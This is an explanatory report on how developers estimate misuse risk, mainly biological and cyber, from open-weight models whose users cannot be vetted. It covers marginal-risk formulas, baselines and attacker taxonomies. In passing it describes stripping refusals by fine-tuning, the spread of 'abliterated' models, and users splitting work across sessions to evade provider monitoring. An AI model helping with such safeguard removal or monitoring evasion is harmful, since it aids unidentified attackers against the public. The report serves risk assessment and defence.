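# Estimating misuse risk from open-weight AI models whose users cannot be identified or vetted

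## What does a developer lose when it cannot know who uses its model?

An open-weight AI model is a model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. A person who has the weights needs only a computer that can run the model. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. Hosted models such as Claude and ChatGPT stay on computers that the provider controls, and people use them by sending requests through an app or a programming interface.

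A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer check who its users are, monitor what they do or take the model back. It still has to decide beforehand whether publishing is safe. To do that, it must estimate the release's "marginal risk", which is how much it would add to the ability of unknown people to do serious harm. Most of the work on this question concerns biological weapons and cyberattacks.

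People often call these models "open source", but most releases contain less than that term implies. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that places few conditions on reuse. Most developers of open-weight models don't release their training code or data, and some attach conditions to the weights, as Meta does with Llama. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a large expert review of the evidence, lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use, through hosted apps and programming interfaces, to unrestricted releases of weights, data and code. For misuse, the release of the weights is the step that matters, and a malicious user can ignore any licence attached to them. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore define an open model by its widely available weights alone, whatever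 else the developer publishes and whatever the licence forbids.

After their initial training, models do not reliably refuse dangerous requests, so developers add refusal training. Human raters score the model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards answers that score well. Developers also write attacks and train the model to resist them. Refusal training changes how the model responds to requests but does not necessarily remove what it has learned about, say, viruses.

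Downstream users adapt a general model to legal drafting or a minority language by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on extra examples. The same procedure can remove the model's refusals, and anyone who has the weights can try it without anyone's permission.

Developers try to leave dangerous knowledge out of their models, but much of it is dual-use, meaning it has both harmful and beneficial uses. Several states pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now inject tiny amounts of it to treat migraine. Skill at finding software flaws helps people who want to fix them and people who want to break in. A developer that removes everything an attacker could use will also remove knowledge that vaccine researchers and security teams need.

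### What a hosted provider can do about misuse

Every request to a hosted model passes through systems that the provider runs, which gives the provider several places to step in.

A developer that hosts its own model can ask who the user is. Anthropic, which develops Claude, asks some users for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, though so far only for a few uses, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. But Techzine (2026) reported that the policy behind these checks, in force from July 8, 2026, does not apply to business subscriptions.

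A provider that can vet its users can also give different people different models, making a risky capability available to a few thousand people but not to everybody. In February 2026 OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for people who defend computer systems, and in April it offered customers in the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model it had fine-tuned for security work. OpenAI explained in May that vetted defenders meet fewer refusals, while requests that could enable real-world harm stay restricted.

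The developer also loses the ability to monitor use. Providers filter a model's inputs and outputs, and some keep records so they can review past use. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for its Fable 5 model for this reason. Records matter because a careful user can make each request look harmless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, splitting the work across sessions so that no single session revealed its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. Its investigators eventually banned the accounts, but by then the group had built an offline simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

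Bans stop some users and slow others, and they also give the developer a partial record of who tried what. Anthropic, for example, mapped the techniques used by attackers behind 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, which were only a subset of its bans in that period. The developer of an open-weight model has no equivalent record, so by publishing the weights it loses evidence for estimating risk as well as control over the model's use.

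If someone finds a way around the safeguards, a hosted provider can change them for every user at once, and as a last resort it can switch the model off. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed the grounds for the order but said it was disabling both models for all customers. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not verify each user's nationality in real time. Anthropic could not identify its users as precisely as the order required, but it could still use the strongest hosted control, which is to withdraw the models from everyone.

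### What ends when the weights are public

Kapoor and Bommasani's paper names five properties that set open models apart, and each of them undoes some part of this machinery.

The first is broader access. A developer can try to limit who downloads the weights, but such limits are hard to enforce: in March 2023, the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model spread beyond the researchers they were meant for. Identity checks and vetted access tiers therefore become less effective, leaving skill and computing power as the practical barriers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the biggest open-weight models take so much computing power to run and fine-tune that the danger from them lies mainly with well-resourced actors. The paper was written for the advisory group Concordia AI and for Z.AI, a Chinese developer of large models. Its argument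 is plausible today for the very largest models but less reassuring for smaller ones, and a user can also rent the computing power from a cloud company.

Open weights also allow customisation. A user can fine-tune the model, compress it or remove parts of it, and can keep or discard its refusal training. Hosted providers sometimes offer fine-tuning too, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that this raises similar problems, but the provider chooses the methods and can close the service.

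An open-weight model can run locally, on a laptop or a hospital's own servers, without sending any data back to the developer. The filters and logs that surround a hosted model are separate software on the provider's machines and are not included with the weights. In a joint paper covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA tell businesses that whoever runs the model now has to supply the controls. A company worried about its own liability will probably do so, but a person planning an attack will not.

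Fourth, the developer cannot recall the model. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take down a copy, which makes the model harder for casual users to get, but neither they nor the developer can remove copies that people have already saved or passed on. The developer can publish a corrected version, but users can keep the old one. As Tse and colleagues observe, any hosted model can later become open-weight, but the change cannot be reversed. The effects also cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open weights as a shared international concern.

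Finally, the developer loses most of its ability to monitor use. By default, it doesn't see requests when people run open-weight models on their own machines, on general cloud services, or through companies that specialise in hosting such models. Only the specialised hosts know which model they are running, so a developer might arrange some oversight with them, but a user who wants to avoid it can go elsewhere. In one of Anthropic's cases, for example, a China-based actor used Claude to build software for choosing air-defence targets, and Anthropic could describe the work down to its roughly 16 modules and 12 versions. The actor had also connected the software to a self-hosted model on an internal network, but Anthropic reports little else about that model.

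The developer is left with the controls it applies before release: choosing the training data, training refusals, testing the model, and deciding whether to publish it at all. A hosted provider can launch with an uncertain estimate of misuse risk and make corrections as it observes use, but an open-weight developer's estimate has to be good enough on the day of release.

The same five properties are also why people want open weights. A hospital or bank can use a capable model without sending confidential records to another company. Researchers who study how models work inside need the parameters, which also let them repeat an experiment years later, when a hosted provider might have retired the model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most universities, small firms and poorer countries must either build on published weights or rent access on another company's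 terms, including its rules on what a model may say. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, partly because defenders against cyberattacks use them. Some of these benefits have limits. For example, some research also needs the training data, and developers of open models learn less from their users than hosted providers do. But the benefits are large, and they may well outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous.

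### Why the work centres on biology and cyberattacks

Researchers might choose a different subject if they based the choice on misuse of open weights that has already happened. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Fraud and disinformation are covered in separate literatures.

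Developers focus on biology and cyberattacks most because the worst case could be so bad. During 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. Companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Of the twelve early frameworks compared in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, eleven cover biological or chemical weapons and ten cover offensive cyber capabilities. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers, in their model reports, and the risk teams of government AI institutes now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack with AI help as a credible concern.

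Biological attacks and cyberattacks pose quite different problems for an estimate. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, points out in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information from a model is one small step in a biological attack. The attacker must still obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. There are few past cases to learn from. A cyberattack can take place almost entirely on computers, where a model can carry out steps itself. In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, AI executed or directed the work. The record of cyber incidents is long, at least for hosted models.

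### Three separate unknowns

A developer may not know who its model's users are, what they intend, or how they have changed the model. These gaps are worth considering separately because evidence about one may not be evidence about the others.

Hosted providers know more about who uses their models than open-weight developers do, but their knowledge is still limited. Anthropic found that one account, opened with a randomly generated email address, was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used it to draft an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour.

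A user's intent is even harder to establish. The chief evidence comes from the biological cases that Anthropic published in September 2026. Anthropic sells hosted models and so has some interest in showing that oversight works, which makes its admissions more credible. In one case its filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. Even after a full investigation, Anthropic does not assert that the scientists in any of its five biological cases meant harm. It concludes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work. Sometimes even the user does not know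 what the work is for. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed that they were doing basic or defensive science.

Hosted and open-weight models differ only in degree in how well the developer can judge a user's intent. A hosted provider has clues, such as where an account connects from, what else it has asked for and whether it hides its affiliation, while the developer of an open-weight model has none. These clues probably work best against amateurs, since Anthropic remarks that openly stated malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor. Amateurs might also gain most from a knowledgeable assistant, so losing even a crude view of intent could matter a good deal. A developer that has published the weights also loses all ability to recall the model, whereas a hosted provider that has misjudged its users can still cut them off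 or shut the model down.

How users modify the model is the unknown most specific to open weights, because a hosted provider runs every version of its model itself. Some modifications are deliberate and visible. A Hugging Face search for "abliterated" models, which users have altered so that they stop refusing requests, returns more than 8,000. Other modifications are accidental, since fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. A version that someone fine-tunes but never uploads leaves no public trace.

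## What exactly is being estimated, and compared with what?

To estimate the marginal risk of a release, a developer compares the harm it expects if it publishes the weights with the harm it expects if it doesn't. The people who might cause harm differ a great deal in skill and motive, so it helps to sort them into classes, such as amateurs working alone, trained biologists and criminal gangs, and then add up the results:

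Added risk = Σₐ Nₐ × (p′ₐ × s′ₐ × h′ₐ − pₐ × sₐ × hₐ)

The subscript a stands for a class of people, and Σₐ means to calculate the expression for each class and add the results. Nₐ is the number of people in the class, and pₐ is the probability that one of them attempts the harm in a given period, say a year. An attempt succeeds with probability sₐ, and hₐ is the average harm from a success, in deaths or dollars. Letters with a prime mark (′) are the same quantities in a world where the model is available. Nₐ has no prime because these people exist whether or not the developer releases the model. If the model's availability leads some of them to try, that raises p′ₐ.

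*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formula, but starts from the number of attacks a year and sums over kinds of attack instead of kinds of people. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits the number of attacks into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes in a year. That split suits cybercrime, where a gang may attack hundreds of times, whereas someone trying to make a biological weapon probably gets fewer chances.

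*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models novices who try to synthesise a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and it counts someone as making an attempt only if they spend at least two weeks on it. A looser definition would include everyone who asks a chatbot a few questions and gives up, which would raise the attempt rate and lower the success rate. Either definition can work, but both rates have to use the same one. A developer would overstate the risk many times over if it counted every idle question as an attempt but took its success rate from a trial with committed participants.

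### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a million people download a model and one in 100,000 of them attempts serious harm within a year. That makes ten attempts. If 1% of attempts would succeed without the model and 3% succeed with it, the expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The release therefore adds 0.2 expected successes a year, or about one every five years if nothing else changes. If each success kills 1,000 people, the added risk is 200 expected deaths a year.

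If the ten attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in the year rises from about 10% to about 26%.

Now suppose the model also makes the project look more feasible, so that one person in 50,000 tries it. With 20 attempts and a 3% success rate, we would expect 0.6 successes. The release now adds 0.5 expected successes, up from 0.2. Doubling the attempts more than doubled the added risk because the 0.1 successes expected without the release stayed the same.

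The newcomers might be less likely to succeed, though. Anterola and colleagues assume that for the most difficult cyberattacks, AI draws in less skilled people, most of whom fail. If the ten extra people in the example succeed only 1% of the time even with the model's help, the total is 0.4 and the release has added 0.3.

The estimate also depends on which classes of user it includes. Suppose we add a thousand specialists, one of whom makes an attempt each year, and the model raises a specialist's chance of success from 20% to 40%. That adds 0.2 expected successes a year, as many as the model added among the original million people. A developer that tested the model only on novices would miss this increase.

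### Which terms a capability test covers

In a capability test, the model might answer hard questions about virology or attack a simulated company network. The score is evidence about s′ₐ, the chance that an attempt with the model succeeds. It can also be some evidence about h′ₐ, if the test shows that the model could help make a more dangerous weapon. It is not evidence about how many people are in each class or how many of them would try.

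Even for success, a test score can differ greatly from the quantity in the formula. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model from April 2026, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten tries, which suggests a 60% success rate. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the rate by multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of such an attack, using an earlier study's figures for ransomware, and got 8.4%. They acknowledge that the two numbers are meant to measure the same thing, but they do not resolve the sevenfold gap.

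Their cybercrime calculation shows how many other inputs an estimate needs. They start from a worldwide cost of about $500 billion a year and divide it among ten kinds of attack. For phishing that steals account details, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, which comes to $80 billion. They then assume that a model like Mythos Preview, offered to the public through an API, would add 20% more attempts and that 12% of the added attempts would succeed, causing another $19.2 billion in losses. Over all ten kinds of attack, the added harm is $67.9 billion a year.

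For open weights, the paper doubles its estimate to $135.8 billion, on the grounds that users can copy the model, strip out its safeguards and build it into automated tools. That reasoning is sensible, but no measurement supports the factor of two, and the paper describes its other inputs as illustrative too. The total covers only the extra attacks. If the success rate of the original 80 million phishing attempts also rose to 12%, that would add another $16 billion. The calculation also leaves out defenders' use of AI, which could lower the total. Nearly three-quarters of the total comes from high-volume crimes such as phishing, where the paper judges defensive AI to be most mature. The estimate is useful mainly because critics can see which assumption to challenge.

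Murray and colleagues tried to estimate every term for nine kinds of cyberattack. No single term drove the increase in risk across all nine. In some scenarios AI mostly brought in more attackers, and in others it mostly raised the success rate or the damage, so a developer that looks only at success could miss much of the effect. The researchers call the figures illustrative, which is fair because most came from language models playing the part of security experts. In the one scenario where nine human experts also gave estimates, the humans expected much larger increases in total risk, in some comparisons more than ten times as large. The humans also disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Still, expert opinion is least settled on some of the terms that capability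 tests don't measure.

Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that, as Anterola and colleagues conclude, nobody can observe any of the terms in an estimate of the risk they pose. Experts can still judge each step carefully, but nobody can check those judgements against a record of real attacks.

### Capability, uplift, marginal risk and absolute risk

Capability, uplift, marginal risk and absolute risk are different quantities, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Capability is what the model can do, as shown by a test score, and it does not appear in the formula. Uplift is how much the model raises a particular person's chance of success, which in the worked example is from 1% to 3%. Marginal risk is the number of successes we expect the release to add, 0.2 in the example, and absolute risk is the total number we expect with the model available, 0.3.

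Uplift reported as a ratio is easy to misread. If an attempt's chance of success rises from 1% to 3%, that is a threefold uplift, and so is a rise from one in a million to three in a million. With ten attempts a year, the second rise would add an average of one success every 50,000 years.

Capability, uplift, marginal risk and absolute risk can differ widely for the same model. A new open-weight model might troubleshoot virology experiments as well as a specialist does. Its capability would be high, but its uplift would be large for a biology student and small for a professional virologist, who already knows most of what it can explain. If another developer had published an almost equally good model six months earlier, the marginal risk of the new release would be small, because anyone who wanted this help could already download it. Absolute risk might still be higher than ever, because the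 earlier model raised it and nobody can recall that model. The developer could therefore truthfully say that its release adds very little risk, even if a government had good reason to be alarmed about the total.

### Choosing the baseline

The terms without primes describe a world without the release, and the analyst has to decide what that world contains. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found broad agreement that openness should be judged by marginal risk, relative to existing alternatives "such as closed models or other technologies". That category is broad, and includes both web search and a hosted model whose refusals a clever user can bypass.

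The answer can depend on this choice. The table below keeps the ten attempts from the worked example and a 3% success rate for attackers who rely on the new model. The other percentages are invented.

| What attackers can already use | Success rate without the release | Expected successes without it | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Web search and hosted models whose safeguards hold | 1.2% | 0.12 | 0.18 |
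| Web search and an open-weight model that is nearly as good | 2.8% | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Web search and a stronger hosted model whose safeguards fail | 3.5% | 0.35 | 0 |

The new model triples the number of successful attacks compared with web search and adds about 7% compared with the existing open-weight model. It adds nothing in the last row, because attackers would keep using the stronger hosted model.

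OpenAI faced this question with gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, then compared it with other models. On biology it scored below o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and about level with or slightly above the best open-weight models. The comparison with o3 is reassuring only if attackers could get o3 to help them. If o3's safeguards stop them, they gain something from gpt-oss even though it is weaker. The comparison with open-weight models avoids this problem, since anybody can download those and remove their refusals. But the researchers trained only gpt-oss for harm and left the other open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, as they were, so the result probably overstates what gpt-oss added.

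Some organisations measure from a fixed point in the past instead. The biological threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, concerns help that takes novices beyond what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. With a fixed baseline, a model doesn't look safer merely because a competitor has published something similar. But this approach measures all the danger AI has added since that date, including the part contributed by other companies' models, which a developer can't undo.

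*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to Murray and colleagues' cyber study, uses "marginal risk" to mean all the risk that language models add compared with a world without them. In debates about open weights, the same phrase usually means the risk that one more release adds when many language models are already available. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a model and still report very different marginal risks. The cyber study itself assumes that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous capabilities, whether from an altered open-weight model or a hosted one with its safeguards bypassed, so its results can't show how much difference openness makes.

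For a decision about a particular release, the most sensible baseline is probably everything that people could realistically use if the developer withheld the weights. This differs by class of user. A skilled attacker may get past a hosted model's refusals within an afternoon, while an amateur may never manage it, so the last row of the table could be right for the attacker and the second row for the amateur. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a hosted release is safe, and advise researchers to examine how well its safeguards work. Hosting may still prevent some harm after a user bypasses the refusals, because the provider may notice and ban them. The baseline also rises with each new open model.

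### Kapoor and Bommasani's six steps

In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for anyone who wants to show that open models add to a particular risk. They adapted them from threat modelling in computer security. One of their own worked cases was the use of open models to find exploitable flaws in software automatically, and it went roughly like this:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it could be a lone hacker, a small group or a state, searching other people's software for a way in.
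2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had "fuzzers", which feed a program malformed input until something breaks, and free break-in kits such as Metasploit. They also need only one flaw, whereas a defender has to worry about all of them.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models. Companies layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything, run the same search tools on their own code, and pay outsiders who report bugs.
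4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded at this with an open model. They showed a piece of flawed code to ChatGPT and to the open-weight Llama 2, and both spotted the flaw. They also doubted that a hosted provider could reliably catch misuse, since plenty of people have good reasons to ask a model for the bugs in some code.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Defenders can use language models too, for example to make fuzzers cover more of a program, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
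6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

The researchers judged the marginal risk to be low. Using the same steps, they found considerable marginal risk, and no good way to defend against it, for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but a user could now fine-tune an open image model on one person, and almost anybody could then run it, in some cases on a phone.

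The steps roughly match the terms of the formula. Steps two and three describe the world without the release, step four covers the difference the release makes, and step five accounts for how defenders may bring success and harm back down. But the framework doesn't require a numerical estimate, and its designers acknowledge that it leaves out the benefits of openness and dangers nobody has thought of yet.

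When they applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, they found six incomplete. A study of personalised scam emails didn't examine whether email filters would stop them. One on disinformation showed that models made propaganda cheaper to write, but didn't look at the cost of spreading it, which may well be the larger expense. The one on cyberattacks named no specific attackers and didn't compare open models with hosted models or with information on the internet. Only the study of child sexual abuse material covered all six steps.

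The biological study, by Gopal and colleagues at MIT, had the most influence on the argument about open weights. It clearly defined the threat as untrained people obtaining a pathogen that could start a pandemic, and concluded that preventing the spread of model weights appeared necessary. But it didn't compare what people learned from the model with what they could have found online, or consider how someone might attempt such an attack without a model. It also offered no evidence that hosted models' safeguards would have stopped an attacker. Kapoor and colleagues, in a summary of their own paper, compare the MIT study with later studies by RAND and OpenAI that included a group with only the internet. In those studies, people with a language model did not do significantly better than that group.

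None of this proved that the risk was low, because a study without a baseline can't show whether a model adds danger. Kapoor and colleagues cautioned that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong, and that little marginal risk in 2024 didn't guarantee the same for later models.

Their verdict on the evidence is now out of date because it concerned models of Llama 2's generation. The software case shows how quickly the evidence can change. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues could cite a system of AI agents that had found 203 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software, and Mythos Preview had found a new flaw on its own. Anyone repeating step four today would start from very different evidence, and would also need to justify again the assumption in step six about the balance between attack and defence. These tools also help the people who fix software, so the new evidence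 doesn't establish that every new open model now has a high marginal risk.

The criticism of evaluation methods has held up better. Tse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and hosted models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

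## Who should a threat model assume when anyone can download the model?

The formula for marginal risk sorts people into classes, which security specialists choose by writing a threat model. A threat model sets out who might cause harm, by what steps, with what resources, and where an AI model would help them. Before releasing an open-weight model, its developer can't leave anyone out of the threat model on the grounds that they would never get access.

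Threat modeling starts with deciding which harms count. Stephen Casper, a co-author of the Belfer Center's pre-mortem, says in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that his group counts a terrorist attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A threat model using that cut-off would include a gang that could shut down hospitals across a region, but not someone who could only deface a website.

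The analyst then lists the kinds of people who might cause the harm, breaks the harm into stages, and asks what stops each kind of person at each stage and whether the model could remove that obstacle. Much of the worry about biology concerns one obstacle, lack of knowledge. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing AI risk, credits the writer Holden Karnofsky with the idea that the people who know how to make a biological weapon hardly overlap with the people who want to make one. An AI model could give the second group the knowledge they lack.

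### Breaking an attack into stages

A biological attack has four broad stages: planning it, acquiring materials, producing the agent and delivering it. For network intrusions, many analysts use the Cyber Kill Chain, a list of seven stages drawn up by the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker researches the target, prepares malicious software, delivers it, exploits a flaw, installs the software, controls it remotely and finally carries out the attack's goal, such as stealing data.

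An attack fails if any stage fails, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Someone with a 50% chance at each of four stages has about a 6% chance overall. If a model made one of those stages, planning, certain to succeed, the overall chance would only double, because the other three stages would be as hard as before. A developer that tests only a model's knowledge of planning will learn little about the chance of a complete attack.

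Murray and colleagues based their cyber estimates on a finer breakdown from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques seen in real incidents. They estimated that AI helped most with getting into a network, running malicious code there and causing damage, although the effect varied a good deal within each of these.

Catalogues like ATT&CK describe what past attackers did. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that these catalogues are less suited to release decisions, which depend on people who haven't acted yet. An analyst has to describe what those people would be able to do.

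### RAND's five tiers

The best-known scale of attackers comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which defines five tiers by what an attacker could bring to one operation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reuse the same definitions:

| Tier | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
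| 2. Professional opportunists | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4. Leading state groups, routine operations | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5. The most capable states, top priorities | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

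RAND designed the tiers to work out how well a company must guard its weights against thieves, but nobody needs to steal an open-weight model. The tiers also put money, skill, headcount and equipment on a single scale, a simplification that RAND acknowledges. This works tolerably for hackers, since groups with more money usually have more skill too, but it works badly for biology. A microbiologist acting alone with $500 and a key to a university laboratory belongs in the bottom tier by headcount and budget, yet knows far more about pathogens than a ten-person ransomware gang.

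### Zhang's six attributes

James Zhang developed his taxonomy as a master's project at Tsinghua University. He scores attackers on six separate attributes, so an attacker can be strong on one and weak on another.

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Prompts a model through existing apps; runs a model independently; builds tools and automated workflows around it; changes its weights; advances the state of the art |
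| Domain knowledge | None that is relevant; knows the concepts and can follow a protocol; has some specific expertise and can plan; works and troubleshoots independently; has intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a cluster of up to four; 4–12 people with an informal leader; 12–30 with defined roles; 30–100 under central command; 100 or more, with knowledge that outlasts individual members |
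| Infrastructure | What anyone can get; restricted laboratories or systems that someone else controls; the attacker's own purpose-built facilities; large, permanent facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000; up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million; more |
| Time | Under a day; up to a week; up to a month; up to six months; longer |

Zhang based the money tiers on what attackers have spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. In 2026 dollars, the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million.

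The evidence for the time tiers is weaker. One source is a database of 1,360 American terrorism cases, only 272 of which recorded how long the planning took. Planning took less than a day in about one in 20 of those 272 cases, and 98% finished planning within three years. For cyberattacks, Zhang used the time intruders spent inside a network before anyone noticed them, which had a median of 14 days in 2025. This measure leaves out preparation, as he acknowledges, so the two sources measure different parts of an attack.

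### How an attacker's profile changes a test

Evaluators often let a model try a task several times and count the task as solved if any try succeeds. Zhang asks whether five tries or 100 would better reflect the time and money an attacker has. If a model has a 2% chance of success on each try and the tries are independent, it will succeed at least once in about 10% of tests that allow five tries and about 87% of tests that allow 100.

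A group with a month and $50,000 could probably pay to have the model try most tasks 100 times. But extra tries help only if the attacker can tell which one worked. A hacker can often tell right away, while someone with 100 different answers to a laboratory question might need 100 experiments to find the right one. A test that gives the model only a few tries may therefore better estimate the risk from a lone biologist.

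The attacker's other attributes also affect how the test should be designed. If the assumed attacker can change a model's weights, evaluators should fine-tune the model as well as prompt it. If the attacker already has some expertise, evaluators can give the model hints on the steps this person wouldn't need help with, so that it doesn't fail the test on those steps. If the attacker is an organised group, the test should run over several sessions, with the work divided among several people. The attacker's budget matters because, according to UK AI Security Institute research that Zhang cites, models solve more cyber tasks when evaluators let them generate more text. A low-budget test may therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do.

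Zhang describes two example attackers. The first is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, who works alone for several months with little money and has access to a shared university laboratory. This person already has much of the knowledge, so Zhang suggests using participants with doctoral-level training to test whether the model helps with planning and logistics. The second is a criminal group of five that wants money within days. It has decent tools but knows little about its targets, so Zhang would test whether the model speeds up research on a target and lowers the skill an attack requires. An evaluator who described both attackers only as moderately capable would probably use the same test for both.

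### What developers have published

Zhang also collected every description of a threat actor from the frontier safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 21, 2026. The descriptions vary widely. Magic, which builds coding models, gives the most specific one, a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing to attack critical infrastructure. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors" for biological and chemical weapons, but gives no figure for the resources. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe any attacker, and Anthropic describes several for biological and chemical weapons but none for cyberattacks.

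Even descriptions of attackers that sound alike can assume different levels of skill. For biological threats, the Emirati company G42 describes someone with only introductory biology experience. Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, and OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. All three are beginners by the standards of a weapons programme, but a model that helps a biology graduate a lot might be useless to someone who has taken one course.

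Several of the same companies promise realistic tests. Meta aims to model competent attackers and account for their money, computing power and access to laboratories. OpenAI wants its tests to approximate the high end of what attackers would do to get results from a model. Zhang points out that nobody can check whether a test is realistic without knowing which attacker it should resemble.

Most of the twelve are known mainly for hosted models, though Meta and OpenAI have also published weights. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly not said publicly what attackers they assume. They may have private threat models, and publishing parts of a detailed one could be dangerous. But outsiders can't check a private threat model, and these developers can't correct a mistake after release.

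Z.AI has since published more than most, including a 2026 framework, written with Concordia AI, that distinguishes four types of user (Tse et al., 2026). Ordinary users don't modify weights and rely on bypass tools that other people have made. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine with public tools. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build automated systems around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power that match a model developer's.

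### One skilled team can supply everyone

Tse and colleagues argue that the interaction between these types of user matters more than any single type. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result. Ordinary users can then download a model that doesn't refuse, even if they don't know how to remove safeguards themselves.

People who can alter models routinely share the altered versions. In September 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to a study by Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, reported in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Many of these models may be too weak to help with anything serious, so the figure is not a count of dangerous models. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the non-profit found no evidence that terrorists or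 extremists were using them.

People who share modified models that no longer refuse requests don't necessarily want to hurt anyone. Some dislike refusals on principle, and others want a model that will write violent fiction. But a hobbyist may make modifications that terrorists lack the skill to make themselves, so a developer who considers only the terrorists' own skills might underestimate what they will have.

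So before a developer can estimate each class separately and add up the results, as the formula suggests, it has to work out what the classes can pass to one another. Software, including altered weights and the automated tools built around them, spreads easily, but a laboratory, a reliable supplier and years of bench practice do not. In Zhang's terms, a beginner can get a good deal of technical sophistication from strangers and some domain knowledge from the model, but not infrastructure, money or time.

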